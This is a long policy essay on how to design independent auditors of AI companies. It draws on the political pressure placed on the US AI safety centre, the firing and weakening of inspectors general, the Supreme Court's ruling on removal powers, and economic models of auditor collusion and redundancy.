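ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) puts the centre's funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of AISI, its British counterpart. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives a figure of about $15 million for 2026, including part of a loan from a government technology fund. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* describes six teams, none of which was hiring at the end of September.

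In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the centre, but he lasted only four days. The White House removed him after realising that he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. The administration was then in a dispute with Anthropic over its refusal to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". The department instead said that it had picked somebody else while Burns was still going through the hiring process, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and by early November the centre still had no permanent director.

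There are good reasons to worry about regulators who come from companies they will test. But under a general rule against this, Burns's time at OpenAI would also have counted against him. If the Post is right, the objection was to one company, and the next director would have reason to consider which companies the White House likes.

In June officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told the centre to pause its public reports on models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Wall Street Journal's account, in which the instruction followed fears that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people mount cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. The pause was to last while the administration carried out an executive order of 2 June, which set up a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. Under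 that order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides when to share the results with developers and researchers. The Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) supported a role for the NSA but asked the White House to let the centre publish as much of its research as possible.

The centre still publishes some research, although ABC News reports that it has stopped. On 17 July it released NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers a Chinese model, and it assessed another Chinese model with AISI that month. NIST also lists draft guidance from the centre that is open for comment until February 2027. However, none of these publications assesses an American company's model. According to a letter by the Democratic representative Ro Khanna (2026), the centre's reports on Chinese models have also reportedly dropped their findings on propaganda and censorship, although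 the administration had told the centre to study both in its own AI plan.

The security argument for secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed report on a model's hacking abilities could help attackers. The argument is weaker for hiding the fact that the centre tested a model and had serious concerns. A government that can classify the whole report can also protect a favoured company without asking anyone to change a finding.

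A government can also ignore an auditor's findings. Transformer reports that the administration put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models after a struggle among the president's advisers. The centre seems to have tested the model involved a few days before it went offline, but the results apparently had little influence on the decision.

### Would closeness to the president help?

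In October The Information reported that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). In November ABC News, citing two anonymous former officials, reported that a White House office had recently begun to supervise the centre informally. Formally, the centre reports to NIST's director. Informal supervision leaves fewer records, so it would be hard to find out later who had asked for a finding to change. Cairncross would also supervise the testers whose reports he had helped to stop. Critics fear that the centre will soften its findings to please the industry, though the ABC News article gives no example of this.

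Others think the move could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department and wanted the centre's leaders closer to where the administration makes decisions about AI. That would address the problem in the Mythos case, where the centre had test results but little influence. Kratsios told Congress in July that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to give the centre a permanent legal basis and $20 million a year, thinks it will eventually need about $100 million.

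Closeness to a leader does not always silence a testing body. The chief technology officer of Britain's AISI also advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute has more influence across government than its American counterpart, according to Transformer. Yet AISI has published an account of its own failed test. The American centre would look much more independent if it published a critical report on a US company that the president favours.

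Obernolte's bill would make the centre harder to abolish. The text published by the House Science Committee (2026) would also require the Commerce secretary to ensure that the director is qualified. This might keep out an incompetent loyalist, but being qualified did not protect Burns.

### Attacks on private evaluators

A president cannot dismiss METR's staff, but officials can damage its reputation or favour other evaluators. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives consider existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. Critics have also attacked individuals at METR over ties to effective altruism.

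Some of the criticism concerns real conflicts of interest. A lead investigator of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR says that he joined after the investigation ended and that it takes no funding from frontier AI companies. An Anthropic employee also left to work at METR. An evaluator can handle such ties by disclosing them and keeping the person off the relevant audit.

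Ties to effective altruism are harder to deal with, because they concern what evaluators believe as well as who pays them. Critics can reasonably ask for evaluators with other views. But if officials raise the issue only after an unwelcome report, other evaluators will learn to avoid writing such reports. This pressure could be strong while companies choose auditors under the White House accord, since a company might prefer a firm the administration likes. Curi mentions that Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, also evaluates AI for clients. A firm that relies on government contracts would avoid being accused of ties to effective altruism, but might hesitate to publish something that embarrassed the White House.

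### Trump v. Slaughter

Congress used to protect the heads of some agencies by letting the president remove them only for a reason such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court accepted this in 1935 in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, a case about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. President Trump ignored these limits when he dismissed dozens of officials, including the FTC commissioner Rebecca Slaughter, and his administration argued that the limits were unconstitutional. On 29 June 2026 the Court agreed by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled the 1935 decision.

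The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains the Court's reasoning. The Constitution gives executive power to one president, so officials who use that power must answer to the president, who must be free to fire them. The Court held that an agency uses executive power when it makes binding rules for private parties, decides cases against them or sues in federal court. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, it upheld removal protections for the governors of the Federal Reserve because of the central bank's "distinct historical tradition". The dissenting judges asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should be exempt.

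A new AI regulator would have no such tradition. If it could block a model or fine a company, the president could probably fire its leaders over a finding. An auditor that could only inspect and publish would have a better case for protection from removal. According to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), Chief Justice Roberts accepted that some offices Congress creates may carry no executive power, but his examples were the courts and the Federal Reserve. The Court did not define the limits of executive power, and it might decide that using a legal right to inspect a company counts as executive power. Congress may therefore have to choose between an auditor that can stop a dangerous project and one whose director the president cannot fire.

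The ruling matters less for the three main AI bills in Congress, because each would put the regulator in the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president can already fire at will. A watchdog's title has not stopped presidents from removing officials either, as Trump's dismissal of inspectors general shows.

Congress still has other ways to limit a president's control. The Congressional Research Service mentions Senate approval of appointments, a minimum number of members for any decision, and supermajority votes that require support from both parties. These rules work best against an agency that might do harm by acting, but an AI auditor could do more harm by failing to look. A president who wanted to prevent an inspection could fire members until too few remained to make a decision, then nominate no replacements. Congress could instead require career staff to send their original findings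 to legislators from both parties on fixed dates, even if the auditor had no director. A president could still order the staff to disobey, but legislators would notice when the findings didn't arrive.

### Private, national and international auditors

The table compares three kinds of auditor, with the weakest point of each in capitals. The ratings are judgements based on the cases above, and good laws could change them.

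| Auditor | Taking its information | Steering its findings | Choosing its people and budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private, such as METR | WEAKEST: courts can order it to hand over files, and a gag could stop it from warning the companies | Officials cannot edit its reports, but can attack its reputation | It picks its own staff, though officials can favour its competitors |
| National, such as a larger CAISSI | Officials may be able to ask for it, unless a law forbids this | Superiors can delay or classify reports | WEAKEST: the president or a minister can replace its leaders, and the legislature can cut its funds |
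| International, such as UNSCOM | WEAKEST: governments that lend staff or equipment can secretly keep copies | Several governments would have to agree, but powerful members have more influence | No single government can dismiss everyone, but large funders can withhold money |

For a national auditor, control of appointments is the worst weakness because it can lead to the others. A director who owes the job to the president may share information and delay reports without being ordered to. Private and international auditors are both weakest at keeping information from governments. A private auditor needs a law limiting what courts and officials can demand from it. An international auditor needs its own equipment. It also needs inspectors who are its own employees wherever possible, as the UN panel advised for UNSCOM.

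An international auditor also needs a country's permission to enter. Iraq shut UNSCOM out, and the United States could do the same to an auditor of AI companies on its territory. Few countries could pressure the United States into letting the auditor back in.

The best choice of auditor also depends on who might seize power. A company could not dismiss a national auditor with a legal right of entry or keep it out, so the auditor would be a strong check on a chief executive. But it would be a poor check on a president, who could replace its director and then use its logs to find out which company had the strongest model. A private auditor with independent funding could still warn the public about such a president, unless a gag order covered what it knew.

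## What does the record of inspectors general show?

An inspector general is an official inside a US government agency who has a legal right to see the agency's records. Inspectors general report both to the head of their agency and to Congress, and they are among the closest existing equivalents to a central auditor with permanent access. They have exposed serious failures, including at the FBI, but their work depends on the president leaving them in office and on agencies handing over records. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in one evening. A court found that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them.

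### An auditor inside the agency

There are 70 inspectors general whose offices Congress created by law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026). The president appoints half of them with the Senate's approval, mostly at the larger agencies. The heads of the agencies they watch appoint the other half.

The Inspector General Act of 1978 lets inspectors general hire their own staff, take complaints from employees and demand documents. An agency's head cannot stop an investigation, except in some national security cases. Inspectors general can recommend remedies but cannot order them. They must report suspected crimes to the attorney general.

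Under the Act's system of dual reporting, the inspector general gives the agency's head a report every six months. The head then has 30 days to send it to Congress, and may add comments but not change it. For especially serious problems, the head has only seven days. The agency therefore gets a chance to fix its faults, and Congress hears of them even if the agency would rather it didn't, although the reports pass through the agency's head, whom they may embarrass.

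Congress has strengthened the Act several times, usually after something went wrong.

| Law | What had gone wrong | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | Congressional investigators had found mismanagement and weak internal auditing at the health, education and welfare department | Independent inspectors general at 12 agencies |
| 2008 | Some agency heads had put pressure on their inspectors general, and an inquiry had found NASA's too close to the agency's leaders | 30 days' notice to Congress before a removal; budget requests that Congress can see; a council to coordinate inspectors general and investigate complaints about them |
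| 2016 | The Justice Department had withheld records from its inspector general | A stronger right to records, and permission to compare agencies' databases |
| 2022 | Presidents of both parties had removed inspectors general with little explanation | Detailed reasons for each removal; limits on suspending inspectors general and on who may replace them temporarily |

### The fight over "all records"

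The 1978 Act gave inspectors general access to "all records" of their agencies. Congress added an inspector general for the Justice Department in 1988, and for years that office received even very sensitive files. In 2010 FBI lawyers began to argue that other laws restricted who could see grand jury testimony, wiretaps and credit reports. They started to check files before releasing them, which delayed several reviews, including one of how the government had detained witnesses after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

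In July 2015 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the executive branch, largely backed the FBI. It accepted that the inspector general could see the protected records for many purposes, such as investigating misconduct by law enforcement officers, but not for every review. It reasoned that when Congress granted access to "all" records in 1978, it had not said clearly enough that this overrode the other laws. The inspector general, Michael Horowitz, objected that the department under review would now decide which of its records he needed. Other agencies could have used the same reasoning, since many laws protect certain records.

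The 2016 Act settled the question in favour of inspectors general, who may now see any of their agency's records unless a law mentions them by name and restricts their access. A law giving an AI auditor access to usage logs would need a similar clause, because a company's lawyers could otherwise look for an exception in older laws on privacy, trade secrets or export controls.

Horowitz's review of the FBI's surveillance of Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's 2016 campaign, shows what this access can achieve. The FBI had applied four times to a secret court for permission to monitor Page. The court hears only the government's side, so it could not easily notice what the FBI left out. Horowitz's team examined more than a million documents and interviewed more than 100 people. Its report of December 2019 identified 17 significant errors and omissions in the applications. An FBI lawyer later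 pleaded guilty to altering an email used in the process. The report did not fully support either party's position, since it also found no documentary or testimonial evidence that political bias had led the FBI to open its investigation.

Horowitz then had his staff select 29 other surveillance applications to check whether the Page case was an exception. The FBI could not find the supporting file for four of them, and the other 25 all contained apparent errors or poorly supported statements. An auditor of AI use who found one badly monitored project could sample others in the same way. But the report came more than two years after the surveillance of Page ended in 2017, and an AI company could train and replace several models in that time.

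A legal right to records is also hard to enforce against a department that ignores it. Inspectors general can demand documents from a private contractor and ask a court to enforce the demand, but the Act does not let them use this power against federal agencies. When an agency refuses, they have to complain to its head or to Congress. According to NOTUS's *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’*, the Department of Homeland Security delayed or refused more than 20 requests from its inspector general over six months in 2025, in some cases citing only "management preference". In 2026 the Education Department's inspector general reported that the department would not provide even an organisation chart.

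### How much do inspectors general save?

Inspectors general published 2,042 audits, inspections and evaluations in fiscal year 2024, and their investigations led to 3,675 criminal prosecutions and 1,015 civil actions (Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, 2025). Audits and investigations save taxpayers tens of billions of dollars a year, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* (2026).

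Much of that money is a forecast. Inspectors general add together the sums that investigations recover, the spending that auditors question and the savings they expect if an agency follows their advice. If an auditor finds no receipts for $10 million of a contractor's bills, and the agency agrees that it should not have paid, the whole $10 million can count as a potential saving, even if the contractor has gone bankrupt and will never repay it. Money recovered through court cases is firmer evidence, though somebody else may have pursued the tips that led to those cases if the inspectors general had not.

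The total also leaves out some of the most valuable work. The review of the FBI's surveillance saved little money, but it exposed a failure in the use of one of the government's most intrusive powers. An AI auditor whose budget depended on the number of problems fixed would have a reason to look for many small faults in monitoring rather than spend months investigating an executive's project that might turn out to be innocent.

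### The complaint about Ukraine

In August 2019 an intelligence official complained that President Trump had used a phone call to press Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden, a likely opponent in the next election. The complaint went to Michael Atkinson, the inspector general for the intelligence agencies, who judged it credible and an "urgent concern". By law, the director of national intelligence had seven days to send an urgent concern to the intelligence committees in Congress.

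The acting director, Joseph Maguire, sought legal advice instead. The Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the complaint was not legally an urgent concern, because the president was not a member of the intelligence agencies that the director oversaw. Maguire therefore withheld it from the committees. On 9 September Atkinson told them in a letter that a complaint existed, but did not reveal what it said.

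That was enough for the committees to demand the rest. By 26 September, the White House had released its record of the call, and the complaint was also public. The House of Representatives impeached Trump in December, and the Senate acquitted him in February 2020.

The official route failed because it went through somebody who answered to the president. Atkinson's letter bypassed that person, but it could work only if the committee that received it was willing to act. The Democrats controlled the House and had strong reasons to pursue the matter. A committee run by the president's allies might have ignored the letter.

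The law could give an AI auditor the right to send such a notice to several recipients at once, including members of the opposition. The auditor might say only that it had a serious concern about one company and that an official was withholding the details. This would reveal no training methods or security flaws, so there would be little excuse for blocking it. But if legislators had no power to demand the details, the notice might only prompt the company to hide its records.

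Atkinson lost his job over his decision. In April 2020 Trump told Congress that he no longer had confidence in Atkinson and would remove him in 30 days, the notice period the law required. Trump also put him on leave immediately, which made the notice period almost meaningless. The 2022 changes restrict this use of leave.

### The dismissals of January 2025

On the evening of 24 January 2025, four days into Trump's second term, the White House dismissed between 17 and 19 inspectors general (sources differ) in a two-sentence email that cited "changing priorities". According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*, their agencies then cut off their access to computers and buildings. Trump did not give Congress 30 days' notice or detailed reasons. Lawfare reports that only two cabinet departments, Justice and Homeland Security, kept their inspectors general.

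Eight of the dismissed officials sued. The government argued that the president could remove them without giving a reason or waiting 30 days. A former Transportation Department inspector general supported the government, arguing in the *Brief of Amicus Curiae Hon. Eric J. Soskin* (2025) that the Constitution normally lets a president dismiss such officials at will.

Judge Ana Reyes ruled in September 2025 that it was "obvious" that Trump had broken the law. Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides* (2025) reports that she nevertheless refused to reinstate the eight. If she had, Trump could have given Congress proper notice and removed them again 30 days later. She postponed a decision on back pay until the Supreme Court had ruled on the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies. The Court ruled in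 Trump's favor in June 2026, and Reyes then told both sides to prepare for the next stage. The case was still open in late July.

The law had never limited a president's reasons for removing most inspectors general. It required an explanation, on the assumption that a president would avoid removals that looked bad or that Congress would respond to them. Trump put up with the criticism, and the Senate later confirmed some of his replacements. Members of Congress who opposed the dismissals had no quick way to undo them.

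Some inspectors general have stronger protection because several people must agree to remove them. Removing the Postal Service's inspector general requires cause and the written agreement of at least seven of its nine governors and three members of another commission. The Capitol Police's inspector general can be removed only by a unanimous vote of the board that oversees the force. A similar rule for an AI auditor's director would work best if the people voting came from different parties or institutions, since one president could otherwise appoint them all.

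### The new inspectors general

Trump's appointments changed the offices more than the vacancies did. Cheryl Mason was a senior adviser to the head of the Veterans Affairs Department before she became its inspector general. NOTUS reports that she stopped issuing public early warnings after the department complained that they distracted its senior staff. She also removed sections from her staff's drafts of a report about the loss of primary care doctors. Mason told NOTUS that the warnings had little effect and that she alone makes the final decisions. She told her staff that the deleted sections were outside the report's scope. All of this may be true, but the department benefited from the deletions.

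Anthony D'Esposito, the Labor Department's inspector general and a former Republican congressman, appeared with Trump at a campaign event and urged people to vote Republican. The housing department's acting inspector general told staff that Congress had meant him to be the secretary's "strong right arm". Employees at several offices said colleagues were afraid to write anything unwelcome. A White House spokesperson said Trump was restoring integrity to government and called his nominees highly qualified.

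These offices are also issuing fewer reports. The Partnership for Public Service found that inspectors general at cabinet departments issued 15% fewer audit reports and 25% fewer investigative reports in the first half of fiscal year 2026 than they averaged between 2020 and 2024. Their staff had shrunk by 19% since December 2024. The three offices that lost the largest share of staff, at the treasury, education and housing departments, also had the largest falls in investigative reports, so staff shortages probably explain a good part of the decline. Government shutdowns may explain some more. The figures measure the number of reports and not their quality, so they would not reflect what happened to the report on doctors.

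At an AI auditor, changes like those at Veterans Affairs would be harder to detect than a mass dismissal. A new director could keep the office open, publish reports on schedule and cut only the paragraph about an executive who had sole use of an unreleased model. Outsiders would learn of the cut only if someone leaked the draft, as happened to Mason, or if the law required the auditor to give earlier drafts to an independent reviewer.

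### Cutting off the council

Inspectors general share a council, created by the 2008 Act, which trains their staff, recommends candidates for vacancies and runs a public website of their reports. Its money comes mainly from its members' budgets. In September 2025 the White House budget office declined to release the council's money, and the council shut down for more than a month. Its website went offline, along with several that it hosted for individual inspectors general. According to the Congressional Research Service, the public lost access to many reports and to web pages for reporting fraud.

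The money came back in November, but officials had hidden the work of many watchdogs without cutting their individual budgets, because the offices relied on the same body for their websites. An AI auditor could protect itself by giving copies of its public reports to libraries, universities and legislators, and by taking complaints through more than one channel.

A bill moving through the House with Republican support would abolish the council and give some of its work to the same budget office. Former leaders of the council have suggested their own reforms (Newhouse, 2026, *Inspectors general are facing an identity crisis*).

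### Joseph Cuffari and the watchdogs' watchdog

The council also investigates its own members through its Integrity Committee, which receives complaints about inspectors general and their senior staff, arranges an inquiry and reports the result. The committee cannot dismiss anyone, and only the president can act on findings about an inspector general the president appointed.

The committee's most prominent recent case concerned Joseph Cuffari, who became inspector general at Homeland Security in 2019. His office learned that Secret Service text messages from around the time of the January 2021 attack on the Capitol were missing, but did not tell Congress for months. The committee investigated other complaints about him for roughly three years, and its findings became public in October 2024. It concluded that Cuffari had misled the Senate about an earlier investigation into his conduct, and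 had abused his authority by spending about $1.4 million on a law firm's investigation of senior staff who had clashed with him. The committee recommended that President Biden take action, up to and including removal.

Cuffari, the subject of the strongest formal finding against any of these officials, kept his job under Biden and again when Trump took over and dismissed most of the others. Presidents may hesitate to remove even a bad inspector general because it looks like an attack on oversight. But if they ignore findings of misconduct and dismiss officials who have done nothing wrong, investigations do little to deter misconduct.

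In March 2026 Cuffari himself complained to Congress that the department had "systematically obstructed" his office, according to Public Citizen's *Undoing Accountability*. He said that it had revoked or refused access to at least eight databases, and that Kristi Noem, the homeland security secretary, had asked for a list of all his open cases, including criminal ones, to consider whether to end any. The department's general counsel replied that neither Noem nor the counsel wanted to stop an investigation, and that Noem only wanted to judge whether using such a power might ever be appropriate, according to The Standing's *DHS systematically obstructed its inspector general* (2026). Even if that was her only purpose, suspects could learn from such a list that they were under investigation.

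Cuffari's letter complicates the case against him. Although colleagues had found him guilty of misconduct, he still told Congress about obstruction by the administration that had kept him in office. Congress was right to want both his evidence and an inquiry into his conduct. An AI auditor would also need a body that could investigate its director without stopping the auditor's other work. The body's investigations should have a deadline, since three years is too long to leave a compromised director in charge of every company's usage logs. It should also be able to suspend the director after serious findings, with the agreement of people from more than one institution.

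The Integrity Committee has faults too. The GAO, Congress's audit office, examined it in 2026 and recommended more consistent procedures and better reporting. Every overseer needs oversight, and the practical way to end the chain of oversight is to have the last overseer report to people who do not depend on each other for their jobs.

### Which protections lasted?

The protections that held up best needed no further cooperation from the president. Congress funds most of the larger offices through separate accounts and can see what each inspector general originally asked for. The president's budget proposal would have given cabinet-level offices an average of 12% less than they received in 2024, with cuts of 28% at Interior and Justice, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Weakening the watchdogs*. But Congress has not cut their funding, on average, since 2024. Separate accounts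 do not protect staff numbers, which fell by 19%.

Public reporting has also survived in part. The law requires most inspectors general to post audits online within three days of giving the agency the final version. When the Education Department withheld information about its staff cuts, its inspector general's final report included a section on what the auditors could not examine. Such a section doesn't recover the missing records, but it keeps readers from taking a limited audit as evidence that nothing is wrong. The six-monthly reports are less dependable because they go through agency heads first. One from Homeland Security took nine months to reach the public, about five months longer than the law allows, although shutdowns caused part of the delay.

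Other protections worked only because earlier presidents had mostly respected them. These include notice before a removal, the choice of nonpartisan inspectors general, the release of the council's money and prompt access to records. Even the GAO, which works for Congress, has struggled with access. One GAO employee told NOTUS that the office did not start a few projects in 2025 because agencies would not have cooperated. An auditor can keep its director and its budget and still learn very little if the people it audits refuse to cooperate and face no penalty.

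### If the watched body is a company

An auditor of AI companies would have some advantages over an inspector general inside government. A court could order a company to hand over its usage logs and fine it for refusing. The auditor could report suspected crimes to a prosecutor who did not work for the company, whereas a department's inspector general reports them to an attorney general who serves the same president as the department's head. A chief executive could not dismiss the auditor unless the law let companies choose their own auditors.

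An AI company could resist an auditor in ways that a government department normally cannot. It could spend months in court over whether a record was a trade secret, donate to the legislators who set the auditor's budget, or offer the auditor's staff much better pay. It could also move a project to a subsidiary or another country, so the law would have to cover everyone who controls or runs the company's models. Most inspectors general can demand documents from people outside the government but cannot compel them to testify, so an official can sometimes avoid an interview by resigning. An AI auditor would need the power to question former employees too, or engineers could avoid interviews in the same way.

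Dual reporting would also have to change. A report that went first to the chief executive would warn the person most likely to be running a secret project. The auditor could report ordinary monitoring faults to the company, which has good reason to fix them, and send findings about the company's leaders straight to the board's independent members and to legislators from both parties.

These changes would not help if the government were protecting the company. A president who wanted a friendly chief executive's private project to continue could replace the auditor's director and tell prosecutors to ignore the auditor's reports. The company could then refuse access with little fear of a court case. In January 2025 the inspectors general lost their jobs before any judge had heard from them. An AI auditor's staff would be useful in such a case only if they had already sent their evidence to other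 people.

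## Is one auditor safer than several?

Having several auditors makes a finding harder to suppress, because anyone who wants to suppress it has to silence all of them. It also makes secrets easier to steal, because a thief can target the auditor with the worst security. Extra auditors add little protection if they can all fail for the same reason, for example because one president can dismiss them all. How they share the work also matters. American bank supervision was stricter when two supervisors examined the same bank in each cycle than when they took turns.

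### The case for one auditor

A single auditor could notice patterns that nobody watching one company would see. Suppose the same security contractor has unrestricted access to the strongest models at three companies. An auditor with one company's log would see a contractor doing an ordinary job, and only an auditor with all three would see that one small firm can use most of the world's best models.

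A single auditor could also compare companies by one standard. With separate auditors, company A's might count everyone with permission to use its strongest model, while company B's counts only those who used its model that month. If A reports 40 users and B reports four, B looks more worrying, but the difference may come only from how the users were counted.

With only one auditor, companies could not shop for a lenient one, although they could still press it to change its staff, as Enron did with Andersen. Fewer offices would hold the companies' secrets, and skilled evaluators would not be split among several organisations. Laffont (2000), in *Multiregulation and Development*, advises poor countries to start with fairly centralised regulation of technical industries such as electricity, because trained regulators are scarce, and to divide the work once they have more of them. AI evaluators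 are scarce everywhere, so the same advice might apply, but somebody could capture a central AI auditor before it was divided and would then have a strong reason to keep it whole.

Some of these advantages do not require a single auditor. Several auditors could follow one rulebook, and Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping among them. They also suggest that auditors form consortia when one organisation lacks the expertise. Several auditors would find it harder to match a single auditor's view across companies. They could pool their lists of users to find the contractor in the example, but whoever kept the pooled list would hold some of the most sensitive information that a central auditor would have.

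### Why a supervisor sides with the supervised

The economic case for several auditors starts from a theory of collusion by the economist Jean Tirole. His working paper *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985), published as an article the following year, studies organisations with three levels: a principal who wants something done, an agent who does it, and a supervisor, such as an auditor, who watches the agent and reports to the principal.

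In another example, a worker makes parts, and some are faulty. A production engineer inspects a sample and tells the employer how many faults it has. The more faults the engineer reports, the less the employer pays the worker. If the employer can see every payment between the worker and the engineer, a flat salary is enough to keep the engineer honest, since lying brings no gain. But if the worker can secretly reward the engineer, both gain when the engineer reports fewer faults than there are and they share the extra pay. The engineer's reports then become worthless, and the employer would be better off without an engineer.

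That result is extreme because the employer has no other evidence of quality. If customers later returned faulty parts, the employer could make the engineer's pay depend on the returns. Auditing for a secret project is closer to the extreme case, because there might be no independent proof of the project until it had succeeded.

Tirole expects most hidden rewards to take forms other than money, because money is easier to trace. A defence contractor may hire an official who was kind to it, and can always say that it wanted the official's talent. The agent is also well placed to enforce the bargain because, unlike the principal, it knows what it did and can tell whether the supervisor covered for it. Tirole concludes that long relationships between supervisors and the people they watch make collusion easier, which is an argument for rotating supervisors. He adds that a supervisor can also collude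 with the principal against the agent. A government might collude with an auditor in this way to take control of an AI company.

### What a second auditor does to a bribe

If two auditors hold the same evidence, a company gains nothing by bribing only one of them. Laffont and Martimort (1999) develop this idea in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* to explain why governments might divide regulatory work. They find that splitting tasks and sources of information among regulators who might be corrupt can leave each with less room to collude. The following example adapts a simpler version of the theory that Laffont later set out with Mathieu Meleu.

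Suppose hiding a finding is worth 100 to a company, and half the value of any bribe is lost in transfer, perhaps because the company has to disguise it as a consulting job that the auditor values at less than it costs. The company would pay up to 100, so the auditor could receive up to 50. A reward of just over 50 for reporting the finding would therefore keep a single auditor honest.

If two auditors both hold the evidence, the company has to bribe both. If it divides its 100 equally, it spends 50 on each auditor, who receives only 25, so a reward of just over 25 each is enough to outbid the bribe. An unequal split would also fail, because the company would have to spend more than 50 on each auditor and has only 100.

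The rewards still add up to just over 50, so their funder saves nothing. Laffont finds a saving only if each auditor must answer the company's offer without knowing what the other has found. Suppose that, when there is something to find, both auditors find it 60% of the time, only the first finds it 15% of the time, only the second finds it 15% of the time, and both miss it 10% of the time. An auditor with the evidence then knows there is an 80% chance (60 ÷ 75) that the other has it too. The company has no reason to pay for silence if the other auditor reports it, so the bribe of 50 is worth only 10 on average (20% of 50).

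A flat reward of just over 10 would be enough if each auditor expected the other to be honest. But if each expected the other to take a bribe, both might take one. Laffont's remedy is to pay the full 50 only to an auditor who reports something the other does not. The table shows the average cost of rewards each time there is something to find, ignoring the small extra amount that makes honesty more profitable than a bribe.

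| Arrangement | Reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| One auditor with both sources of information | 50 for each finding | 45 (90% of 50) |
| Two auditors who know what each other has found | 25 each if both have the evidence, 50 if only one does | 45 |
| Two auditors who decide separately | 50 to a sole reporter, nothing if both report | 15 (30% of 50) |

The saving of 30 has to cover the cost of running a second auditor. Auditors who talk to each other could also agree that only one will report and share the 50. The finding would still come out, but it would cost more.

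### What the model leaves out

The example assumes that auditors care only about money, that they can hide evidence but not invent it, and that somebody trustworthy pays the rewards. It also assumes the auditors do not collude. Laffont calls this the main weakness of all such arguments, because two auditors who collude perfectly are no better than one. He thinks a government can make collusion harder by giving the auditors different sources of information, so that neither is sure what the other knows. He also warns against having regulators supervise each other, since they can easily agree to be lenient with one another. If AI auditors need an overseer, it should therefore be a separate body, like the "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues propose.

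Laffont also finds that dividing regulators would be more useful in countries with weak institutions, where bribery is easier, but regulators there are more likely to collude with each other. AI auditors would face the same problem if the government were protecting the companies they inspected.

The assumption that secrecy is worth 100 is a more serious limitation in the coup scenarios. An executive who expects to control a state can promise an auditor a ministry or threaten them. If secrecy were worth 10,000, the two auditors would need rewards of more than 2,500 each, and if the prize were large enough, no public budget could match the offer. Rewards might prevent a company from hiding an ordinary safety failure, but a second auditor would help against a coup mainly by forcing the plotters to approach more people, any of whom could refuse and raise the alarm.

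### When honest auditors disagree

Even incorruptible auditors make mistakes, and the effect of having two depends on what happens when they disagree. Laffont uses a model by the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz to compare requiring both reviewers to approve a project with letting it go ahead if either approves.

Suppose each auditor wrongly clears 20% of dangerous projects and wrongly objects to 10% of harmless ones, and that their mistakes are unrelated. If both must approve, 4% of dangerous projects (0.2 × 0.2) and 81% of harmless ones (0.9 × 0.9) get through. If one approval is enough, 36% of dangerous projects and 99% of harmless ones get through. Laffont finds that requiring both approvals is better when mistakes do great harm and bad projects are common. He mentions public health and security, where a mistake could threaten a whole society.

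Secret bids for power would be extremely harmful but probably very rare, so most objections would concern innocent research. If an objection stopped the work, companies would lose nearly a fifth of their harmless projects and would soon lobby to weaken the auditors. False alarms would do much less harm if an objection only started a closer investigation, so auditors without the power to halt work can investigate whenever one of them is worried.

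Two auditors could also look for different things. Laffont describes a model by Tirole and Mathias Dewatripont in which one investigator looks for evidence in favour of a project and another for evidence against it. A lone investigator who has found strong evidence for one side has little reason to look for evidence against it. At an AI company, one team could try to show that an unexplained training run was an attempt to plant a secret loyalty, while another looked for an innocent explanation.

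### When auditors fail together

Suppose each of three auditors has a 20% chance of being captured, independently of the others. The chance that all three are captured is then 0.8% (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), so three auditors are 25 times less likely than one to allow a cover-up that requires capturing every auditor.

Now suppose that 10 of those 20 percentage points come from an event that captures all three auditors at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. If the event does not happen, each auditor still has about an 11% chance of capture on its own, which keeps its total risk at 20%. Overall, the chance of losing all three is about 10% (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.11³), and adding more auditors could not bring it below 10%. Halving the shared risk to 5 points, with each auditor's total still at 20%, would cut the chance of losing all three to about 5%.

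Real auditors could easily fail for the same reason. US inspectors general worked in separate offices, but one president dismissed about 17 of them in an evening. AI evaluators might depend on the same few donors, hire from the same companies or use the same AI model to read logs. If a company gives every auditor the same falsified log, even honest auditors could all reach the wrong conclusion.

Adding auditors does, however, raise the risk of harm that one auditor can do alone. If each auditor has a 2% chance of a leak in a year, and the leaks are unrelated, five auditors have a 9.6% chance of at least one leak (1 − 0.98⁵). If three auditors each have an independent 20% chance of capture, there is a 49% chance that at least one is captured. A captured auditor could not hide a finding that the others had also made, but it could sell a list of security flaws or use the logs to threaten an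 executive.

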